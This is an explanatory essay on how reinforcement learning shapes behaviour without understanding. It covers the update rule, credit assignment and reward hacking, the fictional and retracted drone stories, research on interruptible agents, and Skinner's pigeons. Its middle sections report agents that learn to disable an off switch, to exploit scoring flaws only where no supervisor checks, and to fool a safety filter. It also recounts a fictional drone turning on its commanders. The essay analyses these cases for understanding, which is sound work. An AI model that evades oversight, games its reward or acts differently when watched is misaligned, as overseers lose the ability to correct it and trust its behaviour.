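# Reward without understanding: how agents trained by reinforcement come to do things they cannot explain

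## How reinforcement changes behaviour, and what it leaves out

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by scoring what it does. The trainers let the machine act, score the result, and adjust the machine so that whatever it did before a high score becomes more likely. They do not write out the behaviour they want, and they do not need examples of it. Researchers worked out much of the mathematics in the 1980s and early 1990s, on small networks and toy problems. Engineers now use the method to train robots, programs that play video games and the language models behind chatbots.

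In reinforcement learning, the machine being trained is called an *agent*. Its *policy*, usually a neural network, gives the probability of each *action* it could take in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, and an action is the choice of the next token (a word or a piece of one). *Reward* is the number that the training process assigns to what the agent did. The number doesn't include the reason it was given, so a reward of 1 is the same whether a judge admired the argument or pressed the wrong key. *Reinforcement* is the resulting change in the policy, which makes rewarded actions more probable and penalised ones less probable. The *designers' purpose* is what the people who set the reward wanted the agent to achieve, and it affects training only through the reward.

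Because the policy assigns probabilities to actions, the agent sometimes takes an action other than the most probable one. This is *exploration*, and training depends on it, because an action that the agent never tries is never rewarded. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows in a simplified mathematical model that a kind of answer that starts at probability zero stays there however long training runs.

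The reward is a number that can come from a program, such as a game's score counter, or from a person. Because people are slow at scoring outputs, developers often train a second model, a *reward model*, to do it instead. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, traces this arrangement to InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained in 2022 with a reward model built from human preferences. Developers later began to reward models for answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a maths problem. Since 2024 they have also trained agents that browse the web or write software over dozens of turns.

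*Supervised fine-tuning*, the main alternative to reinforcement, trains a model to imitate example outputs without using a reward. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with the sum 2 + 2, where "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" are all correct. A model that imitates a teacher who prefers to write "four" learns that preference along with the arithmetic, whereas a model rewarded for correctness receives the same reward for all three replies.

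### The update rule

The basic rule goes by the name REINFORCE, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave to a whole family of algorithms. In its plainest form, the adjustable numbers inside the policy (its parameters, written θ) move after each trial by

Δθ = α · r · ∇θ log π(a | s)

Here α is the learning rate, which scales the steps, and r is the reward. The last factor is the gradient of the log-probability of the action a that the agent took in situation s, which gives the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely. A large reward gives a long step in that direction, a reward of zero gives no step, and a negative reward gives a step backwards. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) present the rule as imitation weighted by reward, in which the agent copies its own past actions and gives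 more weight to those that brought more reward.

The smallest possible case has two actions, A and B. The policy keeps a score for each and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

π(A) = e^θ(A) / (e^θ(A) + e^θ(B))

Only the gap between the two scores matters. After a trial, the score of the chosen action rises by α · r · (1 − p), where p is its probability before the trial. With two actions, the other score falls by the same amount. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) analyses this kind of policy in detail.

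Start with both scores at 0, so that each action has a probability of 50%, and set the learning rate and the reward to 1. The agent happens to choose A and collects its reward. A's score rises by 0.5, B's falls by 0.5, and the gap of 1 gives A a probability of about 73%. If the agent chooses A again and again collects 1, each score moves by a further 0.27. The gap is now about 1.54 and the probability about 82%. A third rewarded choice would bring it to 87%. The steps get shorter because an action that is already likely has less room to rise. (The exact figures depend on how the policy stores its preferences. Williams's logistic unit, with one weight in place of two scores, would go to 62% and then 71%.)

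The calculation used the action the agent took, the probability of that action, and the reward that followed. It did not use whether the action *caused* the reward. Suppose action A switches on a lamp, and the lamp triggers the scorer. Then someone cuts the wire, but the scorer gives a reward of 1 anyway. The probability of A rises to 73% and then to 82% in both cases. Williams said explicitly that his algorithms work by measuring the correlation between variations in behaviour and variations in reward, and that they keep no model of what produces the reward.

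The same holds for anything that regularly accompanies reward. If the goal happens to be the only red object around, selecting an agent for reaching the goal also selects it, equally strongly, for reaching red objects. This example comes from Turner's (2022) *Reward is not the optimization target*, which argues that agents trained this way need not come to want reward itself.

### When reward has nothing to do with the action

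Two lucky trials prove little, but real causes do show up over thousands of trials, because an action that raises reward is followed by more reward on average than the alternatives are. Williams proved that the average REINFORCE update never points away from higher expected reward, and that with one learning rate for all parameters it points exactly along the gradient of expected reward. If reward is independent of the action, every policy has the same expected reward, so the gradient is zero and so is the average update.

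Suppose every trial gives a reward of 1 whatever the agent does, and the agent has a 73% chance of choosing A. If it chooses A, the gap between the scores widens by 0.54. If it chooses B, which has a 27% chance, the gap narrows by 1.46. Weighted by probability, both changes come to about 0.39, so they cancel on average, because the agent is rewarded for B less often but each of those rewards changes the policy more.

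No single agent follows the average, however. Each must choose an option on the first trial, which shifts its probabilities to 73% for one option and 27% for the other. It then has a 73% chance of moving to 82% on the next trial. After the first trial, each of a thousand such agents would have a preference, but these would cancel out across the group.

How far this can go depends on the version of the rule. Williams describes a simple version, older than his own work, in which the reward moves the probability directly. Under that version, the agent always ends up certain to choose one action. When both actions bring the same reward, the average probability of choosing A stays at its initial 50%, so half of all runs must end with the agent always choosing A and half with it always choosing B. Williams notes that even when one action brings more reward, there is always some chance that the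 agent settles permanently on the worse one. He compares the process to a random walk between two walls, where some walkers still hit one wall even when a steady wind blows towards the other.

The softmax policy adjusts more gently. Mei and colleagues prove that the probability of a neglected action cannot shrink faster than in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of trials, and that the agent therefore keeps trying every action forever. It ends up favouring the best action if the actions differ in their average reward. When the average rewards are equal, a chance preference can last a very long time. Once the probability of choosing A has reached 99%, the agent tries B about once in a hundred trials, and a rewarded try of B lowers that probability only to 93%.

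In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) produced this kind of lock-in on a problem with two actions, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. They ran a relative of REINFORCE 100 times, for 200 steps each, at each of three step sizes. The share of runs that settled on the unrewarded action was 5% at the smallest step size, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest. The cause was the *baseline*, a number that most practical versions of the rule subtract from the reward. The experiment set it at −1, so the reward of 0 counted as +1, and taking the unrewarded action made it more likely. A baseline between the two rewards removes the problem in this two-action case, because the worse action's reward then counts as negative.

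Developers of language models commonly use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt and each is scored against the group's average reward. If every answer earns 1, the policy doesn't change. If the rewards are random, some answers score higher by chance, and the policy moves towards those. Rad and colleagues describe these random shifts with the Wright–Fisher model, which biologists use to explain how a gene with no advantage can spread through a small population. The size of the shifts is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size.

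They also tested the average by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs while varying the accuracy of the checker that decided which programs passed. With an honest checker, the model's success rate on new problems rose by 8 percentage points, to 20.8%. With a checker that passed half of the correct programs and half of the wrong ones, it rose by 0.6 points, to 13.4%. With a checker that passed 50% of the correct programs and 60% of the wrong ones, it fell to 0.16%. The 0.6-point rise is close to the predicted change of zero, but it is a mean over five runs and measures only correctness, so it doesn't show how far any single run drifted in other respects, such as style.

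Theory gives the most reason to expect drift in style. Liang and colleagues prove that if a model starts with no preference among equally correct styles, reinforcement with exact updates does not create one. But real models start with preferences, and real training adds noise because it samples only a few answers at a time. In the equations of Rad and colleagues, which leave out this noise, the kind of correct answer that was most common at the start crowds out the other correct kinds, because it comes up more often and so collects more of the reward. A model could therefore end up with a strong stylistic habit even though no answer earned extra reward for its style.

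### One number for many steps

A real task takes many actions, and often the only reward comes at the end. Working out which actions deserve credit for that reward is the *credit assignment problem*. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and van Hasselt, 2023) defines it as learning, from a finite amount of experience, how much an action influenced an outcome, and notes that the feedback in most decision problems carries little or no information about causes.

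REINFORCE has a blunt answer. It adds up the gradient terms for every step of the episode and multiplies the sum by the one final reward:

Δθ = α · r · Σt ∇θ log π(a_t | s_t)

Williams conceded that this rule amounts to "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times", and that it made learning especially slow. Suppose an agent wins a game with one brilliant move, one pointless move and one blunder that the opponent missed. The win reinforces all three. Over many games, the blunder will occur in more losses than wins, so on average the rule will discourage it. The pointless move will occur equally often in both, so on average the rule will neither encourage nor discourage it, though chance can still make it more or less frequent. But if, for whatever reason, the agent makes the pointless move in every game it wins and in few that it loses, the rule cannot distinguish it from the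 brilliant one.

Language models spread credit over much longer sequences. According to Zhang, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 writes about 23,000 tokens on average for a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. In one software-engineering set-up, agents took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit, so if such an agent calls the wrong tool on turn 3 and the task fails, the dozens of sensible actions that followed receive the same penalty as the mistake.

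One simple repair is to weight each action only by the rewards that come after it, since an action cannot affect earlier ones. Stanford's *Policy Gradients*, a set of course notes, calls this "reward-to-go", and OpenAI's *Extra Material*, a supplement to its teaching pages, proves that actions should not be reinforced for past rewards. This does not help when the only reward comes at the end. *MT-GRPO*, a method described in *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), also scores the early turns as they happen, for instance on the quality of a search, and combines those scores with the final outcome. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) treats which tokens mattered within a turn as a separate problem from how much credit the turn deserves. Zhang counts 56 methods of assigning credit in papers published between January 2024 and July 2026, which suggests that the problem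 remains unsettled.

There is also a limit, proved by Zhang, to what any analysis of an agent's records can reveal. For example, a hidden coin might decide which of two buttons an agent presses, left for heads and right for tails, with every press so far rewarded. In one world, the left button always gives a reward and the right one does so only on tails. In another, the right button always gives a reward and the left one does so only on heads. The agent's records are identical in both worlds, yet the left button is the better choice in the first and the worse choice in the second. To find out which world it is, someone has to restore the same situation, with the coin showing the same side, and press the other button.

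### Four senses of understanding

None of this requires the agent to understand anything, but that claim is imprecise. "Understanding" can refer to four separate pieces of knowledge, and an agent may have some of them without the others.

A company might train a language model to answer technical support requests. The model receives a reward of 1 whenever a customer clicks a button marked "solved". After training, its replies open with a cheerful greeting and end by asking the customer to click the button.

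The model might know *how its acts bring about reward*. Suppose the closing request gets people to click and the greeting makes no difference. Training may have strengthened both because they occurred together. A model with this kind of understanding could drop the greeting without losing any reward.

The model might have learned *what the reward measures*, which is clicks. A model that took the reward to measure repaired faults would be wrong about this, even if it had learned exactly which sentences are rewarded.

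A model might know what the reward was meant for. The company wanted working equipment but rewarded clicks instead because they were easy to count. The model can learn this from a sentence in its instructions and still behave the same way.

Finally, the agent might know *what it has learned to do*. It could then answer correctly if someone asked whether it tends to press customers to close their requests. The update changed the parameters that produce its replies, but nothing in the update rule also produces a correct description of that change.

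High reward is poor evidence for any of the four, since the update rule can produce it without them. Changing the set-up gives better evidence. For example, an evaluator can remove the button, tell the model it is gone, and check whether the model's replies still include the request to click. If they do, the request is a habit that isn't driven by whatever information the model has about buttons.

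### Reward-signal bias

The support model's problems begin with its reward, which depends on customers clicking "solved". Polite customers click it even when the fault persists, while busy ones never click after fixing the fault. *Reward-signal bias* here means a systematic gap between when reward is given and when the designers' purpose is served. The phrase is a description, not an established technical term. Earlier work on reward learning used "biased" to describe an agent that influences which reward it will be given, a property since renamed "rigged".

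Systematic errors matter more than random ones, which training tolerates surprisingly well. In the programming experiment by Rad and colleagues, training with a checker that rejected 70% of correct programs but never passed a wrong one still raised the model's success rate by 3.2 points. Their analysis predicts that if a checker passes correct work more often than wrong work, its errors will mostly just slow learning. That prediction assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass. If a recognisable kind of wrong answer passes more often, such as replies that flatter the customer, that kind receives more reward than competing answers, and the update makes the model more likely to produce it.

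A policy that gets high reward in a way that does not serve the designers' purpose is usually said to be *reward hacking*. The term suggests deliberate planning, which is sometimes involved, but the arithmetic above can produce reward hacking without it. Reward hacking is a kind of behaviour, so a biased signal produces it only if the agent happens to try the acts that the signal rewards too highly, and the bias can go unexploited for a long time. Even when the measure is well chosen, human supervisors can bias the signal by correcting some mistakes and letting others pass, as happens with a drone whose corrections are all in the same direction.

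## A drone trained by one-sided corrections

In two stories, neither of them true, a military drone learns from its operators' corrections and then turns on its own side. One is science fiction published in 2010. The other is a thought experiment that an American colonel presented as a simulation in 2023 and retracted after it made the news. Both are specific enough to test. The update rule would produce some of the drones' behavior, but the rest would require a different kind of agent.

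### Azrael's habits

Peter Watts's *Malak* follows Azrael, an autonomous drone that Watts introduces as "smart but not awake". Its engineers install code that assigns a penalty to civilian casualties. At first, Azrael predicts the collateral damage before each strike and counts it afterwards, but attacks regardless of the prediction. When its predictions come within 18% of the observed damage and stop improving, it gains the power to call off a strike.

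Azrael first uses that power during an attack on a vehicle parked beside a medical shelter. It aborts and sends its analysis to headquarters, which orders it to attack anyway. This is an *override*, an operator's reversal of an agent's decision. Headquarters overrides some later aborts and lets many others stand, but never overrides a decision to attack, however many civilians the attack will kill.

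Azrael begins to pause for a split second before it aborts, but not before it attacks. Nobody programmed the pause, and it is dangerous. Another drone with the same upgrade hesitates in the same way and is in pieces on the ground by the end of the battle.

Azrael also develops an aversion to the wails of wounded people, which are close to 3,000 Hz, while the noises people below it normally make average 197 Hz. The wails are most common on missions with heavy civilian losses, especially those that headquarters forced through, and after enough missions the sound itself works as a penalty. Psychologists call this classical conditioning, in which a signal that regularly accompanies something bad comes to have a similar effect on its own. The engineers wanted fewer civilians to die, but Azrael has learned to avoid the noise they make. When it later sets fire to a cave and hears the survivors wailing,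 some of them the size of children, it shoots them. It has already counted them as dead, so killing them adds no further penalty.

The last habit Azrael picks up is flying barely two metres above the ground, below a boundary it has learned over many missions without knowing it. Ground-based commands have never reached it at that height, so nobody has ever overridden it there.

Repetition is enough to produce all these habits. Azrael doesn't know why headquarters overrides it or what the people giving the orders want. It also doesn't know what it has learned. In Watts's story, the engineers don't examine its workings, and they give it no capacity for self-reflection because that would slow its reflexes.

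In the ending, Azrael applies an explicit rule that anyone who attacks six or more neutral people counts as hostile. Its commanders' overrides have led to attacks on more than six. Azrael cannot distinguish carrying out an attack from causing one by overriding an abort, so it reclassifies its commanders as hostile and flies home with a small nuclear bomb. A new drone with the same rules and the same confusion could reclassify them after a single override. Conditioning contributes only the flight path, which keeps Azrael too low for anyone to call it off. Watts told Lightspeed Magazine that he wanted to avoid the cliché of a machine that transcends its program, so Azrael never "rebels".

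### The one-sided signal in numbers

The hesitation is the easiest habit to reproduce on paper. Suppose a drone chooses once per mission whether to abort or attack, using the two-action softmax policy from the previous section with a learning rate of 1. It starts with a 50% chance of each. Operators override 30% of its aborts, and each override gives a reward of −1. All other outcomes, including every attack, give a reward of 0. The drone cannot tell one situation from another, so its probability of aborting is the same in all of them.

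Suppose also that the training program averages over many missions before each update, which removes the luck. If p is the chance of aborting, the gap between the two scores then changes by

2 · p · (1 − p) · (average reward for aborting − average reward for attacking)

At the start this is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (−0.3 − 0), or −0.15, which lowers the chance of aborting from 50% to about 46%. After ten updates the chance is about 21%, and after a hundred about 2%.

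The formula has no term for whether aborting was right, so the drone can learn to abort too rarely even if every override is correct. Suppose 30% of the aborts were mistakes and the operators reversed exactly those. The other 70% were sound, and the drone's abort rate would still fall to 21% after ten updates, because the operators let its bad attacks pass, which left attacking with a perfect record. Auditing the overrides one at a time would not reveal this bias, because it comes from the corrections the operators didn't make.

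Penalising bad attacks would fix this. If operators also overrode 30% of attacks, attacking and aborting would earn the same average reward, and the average update would be zero. If they overrode 50% of attacks, the drone would become more likely to abort.

In *Malak*, the aborts that headquarters lets stand strengthen Azrael's tendency to abort, but praise makes the paper drone even less likely to abort. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 for every decision that its operators leave alone and −1 for every override. Attacks average 1, since operators never override them, and aborts average 0.4. That difference is twice as large as before, and after ten updates the chance of aborting is down to about 11%.

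If a single drone updated after every mission, its probability of aborting would fall in jumps. Under the original rewards, it would drop from 50% to 27% after the first override, to 8% after the second and to about 1% after the third. About a fifth of such drones would go ten missions without an override and stay at 50%. But no mission could make aborting more likely, so chance could not push some drones toward aborting, as it does when reward is unrelated to the action.

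These results depend heavily on the assumption that the drone can't tell situations apart. Suppose it keeps separate scores for desert and for towns, half its missions are over each, and operators override 60% of its aborts over desert and none over towns. The overall override rate would still start at 30%. After ten updates on desert missions, its chance of aborting there would fall to about 11%, while its chance of aborting over towns would stay at 50%. If most of the desert aborts really were mistakes, the one-sided corrections would have improved the drone's decisions somewhat.

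The drone would do harm if operators overrode its aborts mainly when the target was valuable, regardless of who was nearby. It would then learn to attack valuable targets in a crowd. Telling situations apart lets it learn when operators step in, but not why. A real policy would tell situations apart only imperfectly, because a neural network tends to treat similar-looking situations alike. A habit formed over desert could therefore spread to a town on the desert's edge.

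When an operator overrides the drone's choice to abort, the aircraft attacks. The figures above assign the resulting penalty to the drone's choice, but a training program that logged only what the aircraft did would assign it to the attack. At the start, 65% of missions would end in an attack (50% chosen by the drone and 15% forced by operators), and attacks would average about −0.23 while aborts averaged 0. The same corrections would then train the drone to abort more often.

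### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker "Cinco" Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The society's *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* reported his talk as an account of a simulated test in which an AI-enabled drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites. The drone got points for each site it destroyed, but a human operator had the final say and sometimes refused permission. "It killed the operator," Hamilton said, because the operator was keeping it from its objective. The trainers then took points away for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

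The story spread across social media and several news outlets. On 2 June the Society added a notice in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) notes that an outside organisation can't verify every simulation the Air Force may have run. But the claim's only source had withdrawn it, and Full Fact found no evidence that the incident had occurred, though it could not find out who had devised the thought experiment.

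Hamilton added that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. Whether it is plausible depends on details his account leaves out.

Killing the operator would gain the drone nothing if it could still fire after the operator said no. So the refusal must have physically blocked the shot, and the block must have lifted when the operator stopped responding. The drone must also have earned points for kills that nobody approved. A designer could remove the incentive by awarding points only for approved kills, since the drone could not get approval from a dead operator.

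Suppose all of that is true, and a mission has ten missile sites, of which the operator rules out three. The drone scores 7 if it obeys and 10 if it begins by killing the operator. A drone that learns by trial and error can discover those 3 extra points only by attacking the operator in training, for no reason, and then collecting the reward. If its initial chance of doing so is one in a million per mission, this will happen about once in a million missions. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a baseline of 7, one success would raise that chance to only about 1.06 in a million.

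Those odds depend on the simulator. If it contained only a few objects and the untrained drone fired at random, a stray shot might kill the operator about once every twenty missions, and the drone could quickly learn to do it regularly. But somebody would have had to build a simulator in which the operator is an object on the map, missiles can destroy that object, and destroying it stops the refusals. The tower would have to be modeled the same way, and the drone would have to destroy it by chance too.

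An agent that plans uses a model of the world to predict the results of acts it has never tried, then picks the sequence with the best predicted score. If its model includes the facts that refusals lose it points, come from the operator and travel through the tower, it will identify killing the operator as a plan worth 10 points. Once the trainers penalise that, it will turn to destroying the tower. Such an agent would know how its acts bring about reward and what the reward measures. It might even know that its designers did not want it to do these things. A later section covers agents that work out how they are scored.

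Hamilton's account combines the two kinds of agent. He described a drone that was trained by gaining and losing points, like a trial-and-error learner, but he also said that it "started realising" what the operator was doing, which would require a planner. The story sounds more likely than it is because each kind of agent seems to supply what the other lacks.

### Which learning rules are biased by interruptions

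Seven years before Hamilton's talk, Orseau and Armstrong posed a more careful version of the problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). They assumed the designers had chosen the right reward and asked whether human interventions during training would still teach the agent something undesirable.

Their example is a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or fetch boxes from outside for a reward of 1. Fetching is the more important job. But it rains half the time, and when it rains a human shuts the robot down and carries it in, so the robot gets nothing. Fetching therefore brings about 0.5 on average, less than sorting does, and the robot learns to stay indoors. Nobody meant to discourage it from going out, but it learned from the rescues as if they were part of the job.

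Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. The two rules that Orseau and Armstrong compare don't adjust the probabilities of actions directly, as REINFORCE does. They keep a table of estimates, written Q(s, a), of how much reward will follow in the long run if the agent takes action a in situation s. After each step, the agent moves its estimate towards the reward r it has just received plus the estimated value of what comes next, multiplied by a discount γ that makes later rewards count for less. The rules differ in that second part:

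Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that actually came next

Here s′ is the new situation. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available there, whatever the agent does next. Sarsa uses the value of the action actually taken. If a human forces that action, the interruption affects Sarsa's estimate but not Q-learning's.

Orseau and Armstrong work this through with a discount factor of 0.5. An agent can stay in a place that gives a reward of 0.9 per step, where nobody interrupts it, or use a route that gives 1 per step but passes through a place where an operator may force it to take an action with a reward of 0. Without interruptions, the route is worth 2 in total and staying is worth 1.8. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, the route is worth less than 1.75. An agent that counts the interruptions therefore stays where the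 reward is 0.9 and, like Azrael flying low, avoids the place where the operator can interrupt it.

They call an agent *safely interruptible* if it ends up acting as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property but Sarsa does not. A small change to Sarsa fixes this. When a human forces an action, the update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead.

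The proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every situation, so the success rate of interruptions must start below 100% and approach it slowly. The guarantee also assumes endless training, so a Q-learner stopped after a week might still carry some bias. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether the result extends to methods that adjust the policy directly, such as Williams's. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) say that these methods, like Sarsa, are not safely interruptible unless someone modifies them.

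Deleting the interrupted episodes from the training data can introduce its own bias, even though it looks like a simpler fix. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives a counterexample in which this happens. For example, if operators step in whenever a risky approach goes wrong, deleting those episodes leaves only the approaches that went well, which makes the risky approach look safe.

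This concerns what an agent learns from past interruptions. It doesn't establish that a trained agent will accept being switched off for good or let people change its goals. *New paper* (2016), a summary from MIRI, the research institute with which Armstrong was associated, describes interruptibility as one part of *corrigibility*, the broader property of helping operators correct or replace the agent.

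Orseau and Armstrong's approach would not help the drone that learned to stop aborting, either. Their interruptions change what the agent does without penalizing it, whereas the drone's overrides came with a reward of −1. Q-learning learns from that reward, as any other reinforcement learning rule would. Operators who want to stop a drone without teaching it anything would have to keep their interventions from affecting its reward.

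### Later work on modified actions

Whether a learning rule ignores interventions depends on whether its update uses the agent's own choice of next action or the action actually taken. Leike and colleagues instead explained the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa by whether the rule is off-policy or on-policy. Q-learning is *off-policy*, meaning that it can estimate the value of one way of behaving while the agent follows another, whereas Sarsa is *on-policy* and evaluates the behaviour the agent is following. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that this distinction doesn't determine whether a rule ignores interventions. They analyse a variant, Virtual Sarsa, that is on-policy and still ignores them, because its updates use the action the policy would have chosen next.

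They tested this in Off-Switch, a small grid world designed by Leike and colleagues. A supervisor may freeze the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first goes to a button that disables the off switch. After 100 million training steps, ordinary Sarsa headed for the button, while Q-learning headed for the goal. Virtual Sarsa generally headed for the goal too, although individual runs wavered between the two strategies. So researchers have trained agents that disable their supervisor's controls, in a small-scale version of what Hamilton described. Those agents didn't need to work anything out, because they were bound to wander onto the button eventually.

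A second experiment produced behavior closer to cunning. An agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or for real. Either way, it can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the scoring for an extra point. If it chooses the real task, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, and the agent loses 3 points.

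Langlois and Everitt trained four kinds of agent on this, 100 times each. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose the real task, tried to exploit the flaw, and got caught every time. Ordinary Sarsa chose the simulation, where nobody was checking, and exploited the flaw there. The fourth method was an *evolution strategy*, which tries many slightly different versions of a whole policy and shifts towards those that score best. Its agents completed the task in the simulation without exploiting the flaw, but exploited it in reality.

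The agents had no model of the supervisor and no means of planning, so their behavior was not deliberate deception, though it looks like it from outside. An evolution strategy compares only total scores, and it kept the policies that behaved well under inspection and badly elsewhere because they scored highest. It could find them because the environment had only three states and three actions. Training Hamilton's drone would have required searching a far larger space to find the behavior he described.

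Reinforcement of the kind described in the previous section also adjusts the agent towards higher total reward, so one might expect it to behave like the evolution strategy. Langlois and Everitt did not run it, but they cite a case from richer environments. Saunders and colleagues (2018) trained a filter to block an agent's dangerous actions, and the agent learned to produce inputs that fooled the filter.

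Choosing a rule that ignores interventions also has a drawback. In another of Leike and colleagues' grid worlds, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its moves are then random. Agents trained with Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank it. Both rules estimate values as if the random moves would not happen again, just as they had with the supervisor's interventions. Agents trained with Sarsa and the evolution strategy, which had disabled the off switch, did not drink the whisky.

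Designers have to decide which disturbances the agent should learn about. In Hamilton's scenario, they could implement the operator's refusal as a forced change to the agent's action. A Q-learner trained long enough would then value each missile site as if the agent were free to attack it, and would assign no benefit to removing the operator. If the refusal were instead a fact about the world, such as a missile that does not launch without a code, the same Q-learner would learn about it as it learns about terrain, and removing the operator could increase its reward.

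Of their four agents, Langlois and Everitt prefer Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa. These two earned the least, but they tried to exploit the flaw where a supervisor could see it, and a supervisor who kept having to stop them would know that the reward needed fixing.

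## Pigeons fed on a timer

The drone operators' corrections were lopsided, but they still depended on what the drone did. An experimenter can remove that dependence by delivering rewards on a timer. The American psychologist B. F. Skinner did this with hungry pigeons and described the result in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948).

Skinner kept each bird at 75% of its well-fed weight and put it in a cage for a few minutes a day. At regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, a food hopper swung into reach for five seconds, whatever the bird was doing. Six of the eight birds developed rituals so distinct that two observers could count the repetitions and agree perfectly. One bird made two or three counter-clockwise turns between feedings. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads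 and bodies like pendulums. The sixth made pecking or brushing movements towards the floor without touching it. The birds had done none of this to any noticeable extent before the timed feedings began.

Skinner attributed the rituals to coincidence. A bird happens to be doing something when the hopper appears, so it tends to do it again. If the next feeding comes soon enough, the bird will probably be repeating the act when the food arrives, which strengthens the act and makes a third coincidence even more likely. The food only has to follow the act to strengthen it. The softmax agent picked up a chance preference in the same way, from a numerical reward unrelated to its choices.

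The explanation depends on the interval being short. Two seconds after a meal, a pigeon is still near the hopper and does one of a few things, but after ten seconds it could be anywhere in the cage doing anything. A second feeding that comes soon is therefore more likely to reward the same act as the first. A long wait also gives the bird more time to repeat the act without being fed. Skinner found 15 seconds very effective and a minute much less so, though he could lengthen the interval once a ritual was in place. One bird kept up its ritual at two minutes with no sign of weakening.

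Skinner fed one bird once a minute. It began by turning its head sharply to the left, and over many hours the turn grew into a hop from the right foot to the left. When he switched off the timer, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times, his best-known figure, before it nearly stopped. The hopping came back when he restarted the timer. He let the hopping fade a second time and restarted the timer again, but the bird began walking around the cage instead and never went back to hopping.

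Under the simplest form of the update rule, this bird would not have stopped hopping, because a reward of zero changes nothing. The hop fades only if the absence of food counts as a loss, as it does when earlier rewards have set a baseline above zero.

Skinner called the result a sort of superstition, because the bird behaves as if its act produced the food. He compared it to card players' rituals for changing their luck, and to the bowler who twists his arm after the ball has left his hand.

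His report is short and leaves a lot out. Steele's (2019) encyclopedia entry, *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, lists the missing details, including the number of sessions, how he identified responses, and how close in time each response came to the food. The last of these matters most because the whole explanation depends on it.

### What the birds did just before the food

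Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, recorded the timing of pigeons' behaviour. They fed four pigeons regardless of what they did, every 12 seconds in one condition and at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds in the other. An observer pressed buttons to log 16 kinds of behaviour as they happened. A session lasted 64 feedings, and each bird went through at least 72 sessions.

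The birds' behaviour settled into two parts. Soon after a feeding, when no more food was due, they circled, flapped, pecked at the floor or sidestepped along the wall. Staddon and Simmelhag called these *interim activities*, and they varied a good deal from bird to bird. The *terminal response* came later in the interval and usually continued until the food arrived. All four birds eventually made the same terminal response, pecking at the wall that held the food magazine.

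The way pecking took over is the strongest evidence against Skinner's explanation. For the first few sessions, three of the four birds mostly kept their heads in the magazine opening. Food followed that act most often, so by Skinner's account each feeding should have strengthened it. Instead it stopped abruptly and pecking replaced it. According to Steele, Bird 49 spent more than 90% of the last two seconds before food with its head in the magazine for seven sessions, or 448 feedings. In the eighth session it was pecking the wall, which it had not done in any earlier session. Once a bird had started pecking, it never changed to another terminal response in the remaining 45 to 140 sessions.

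Pecking appeared at nearly full strength almost at once, and it displaced an act that had been rewarded hundreds of times. Reinforcement could explain a slow rise after a first peck happened to be rewarded, but not such a sudden change, so something else must have produced the pecking.

Staddon and Simmelhag turned to Pavlov's principle of *stimulus substitution*, under which a signal that reliably comes before food starts to produce the same behaviour as food itself. Here the signal would be the time since the last meal, and the behaviour would be pecking, which is what pigeons do to food. They cited Williams and Williams (1969; neither is the Williams of REINFORCE), whose pigeons kept pecking at a lit key that signalled food even when each peck switched off the light and cancelled the meal. But they did not think substitution explained everything, since it gives no obvious reason, for instance,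 why their own pigeons aimed their pecks at the wall.

They also tried making the food depend on pecking a key, and the pattern hardly changed. The birds still filled the early seconds with interim activities and pecked towards the end. A real connection between pecking and food may therefore mainly determine where a pigeon pecks, and have little to do with whether it pecks or how often.

Staddon and Simmelhag suspected that some of the rituals of Skinner's birds were interim activities, which early in training can be much more noticeable than the terminal response. One bird's hopping was an exception, because it sped up as the next feeding approached.

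### Nearly identical birds

Timberlake and Lucas, in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior* (1985), tested both explanations in nine experiments and found fault with each. In the first, they fed four pigeons every 15 seconds, and within two sessions the birds were all doing much the same thing. After a feeding they often circled away from the hopper, then returned to its wall and stepped from side to side, bobbed their heads, swung their necks and bumped the wall with their breasts. None of them pecked the wall, as they should have if simple substitution were the explanation. And if coincidence had shaped their behavior, each bird should have developed a different routine.

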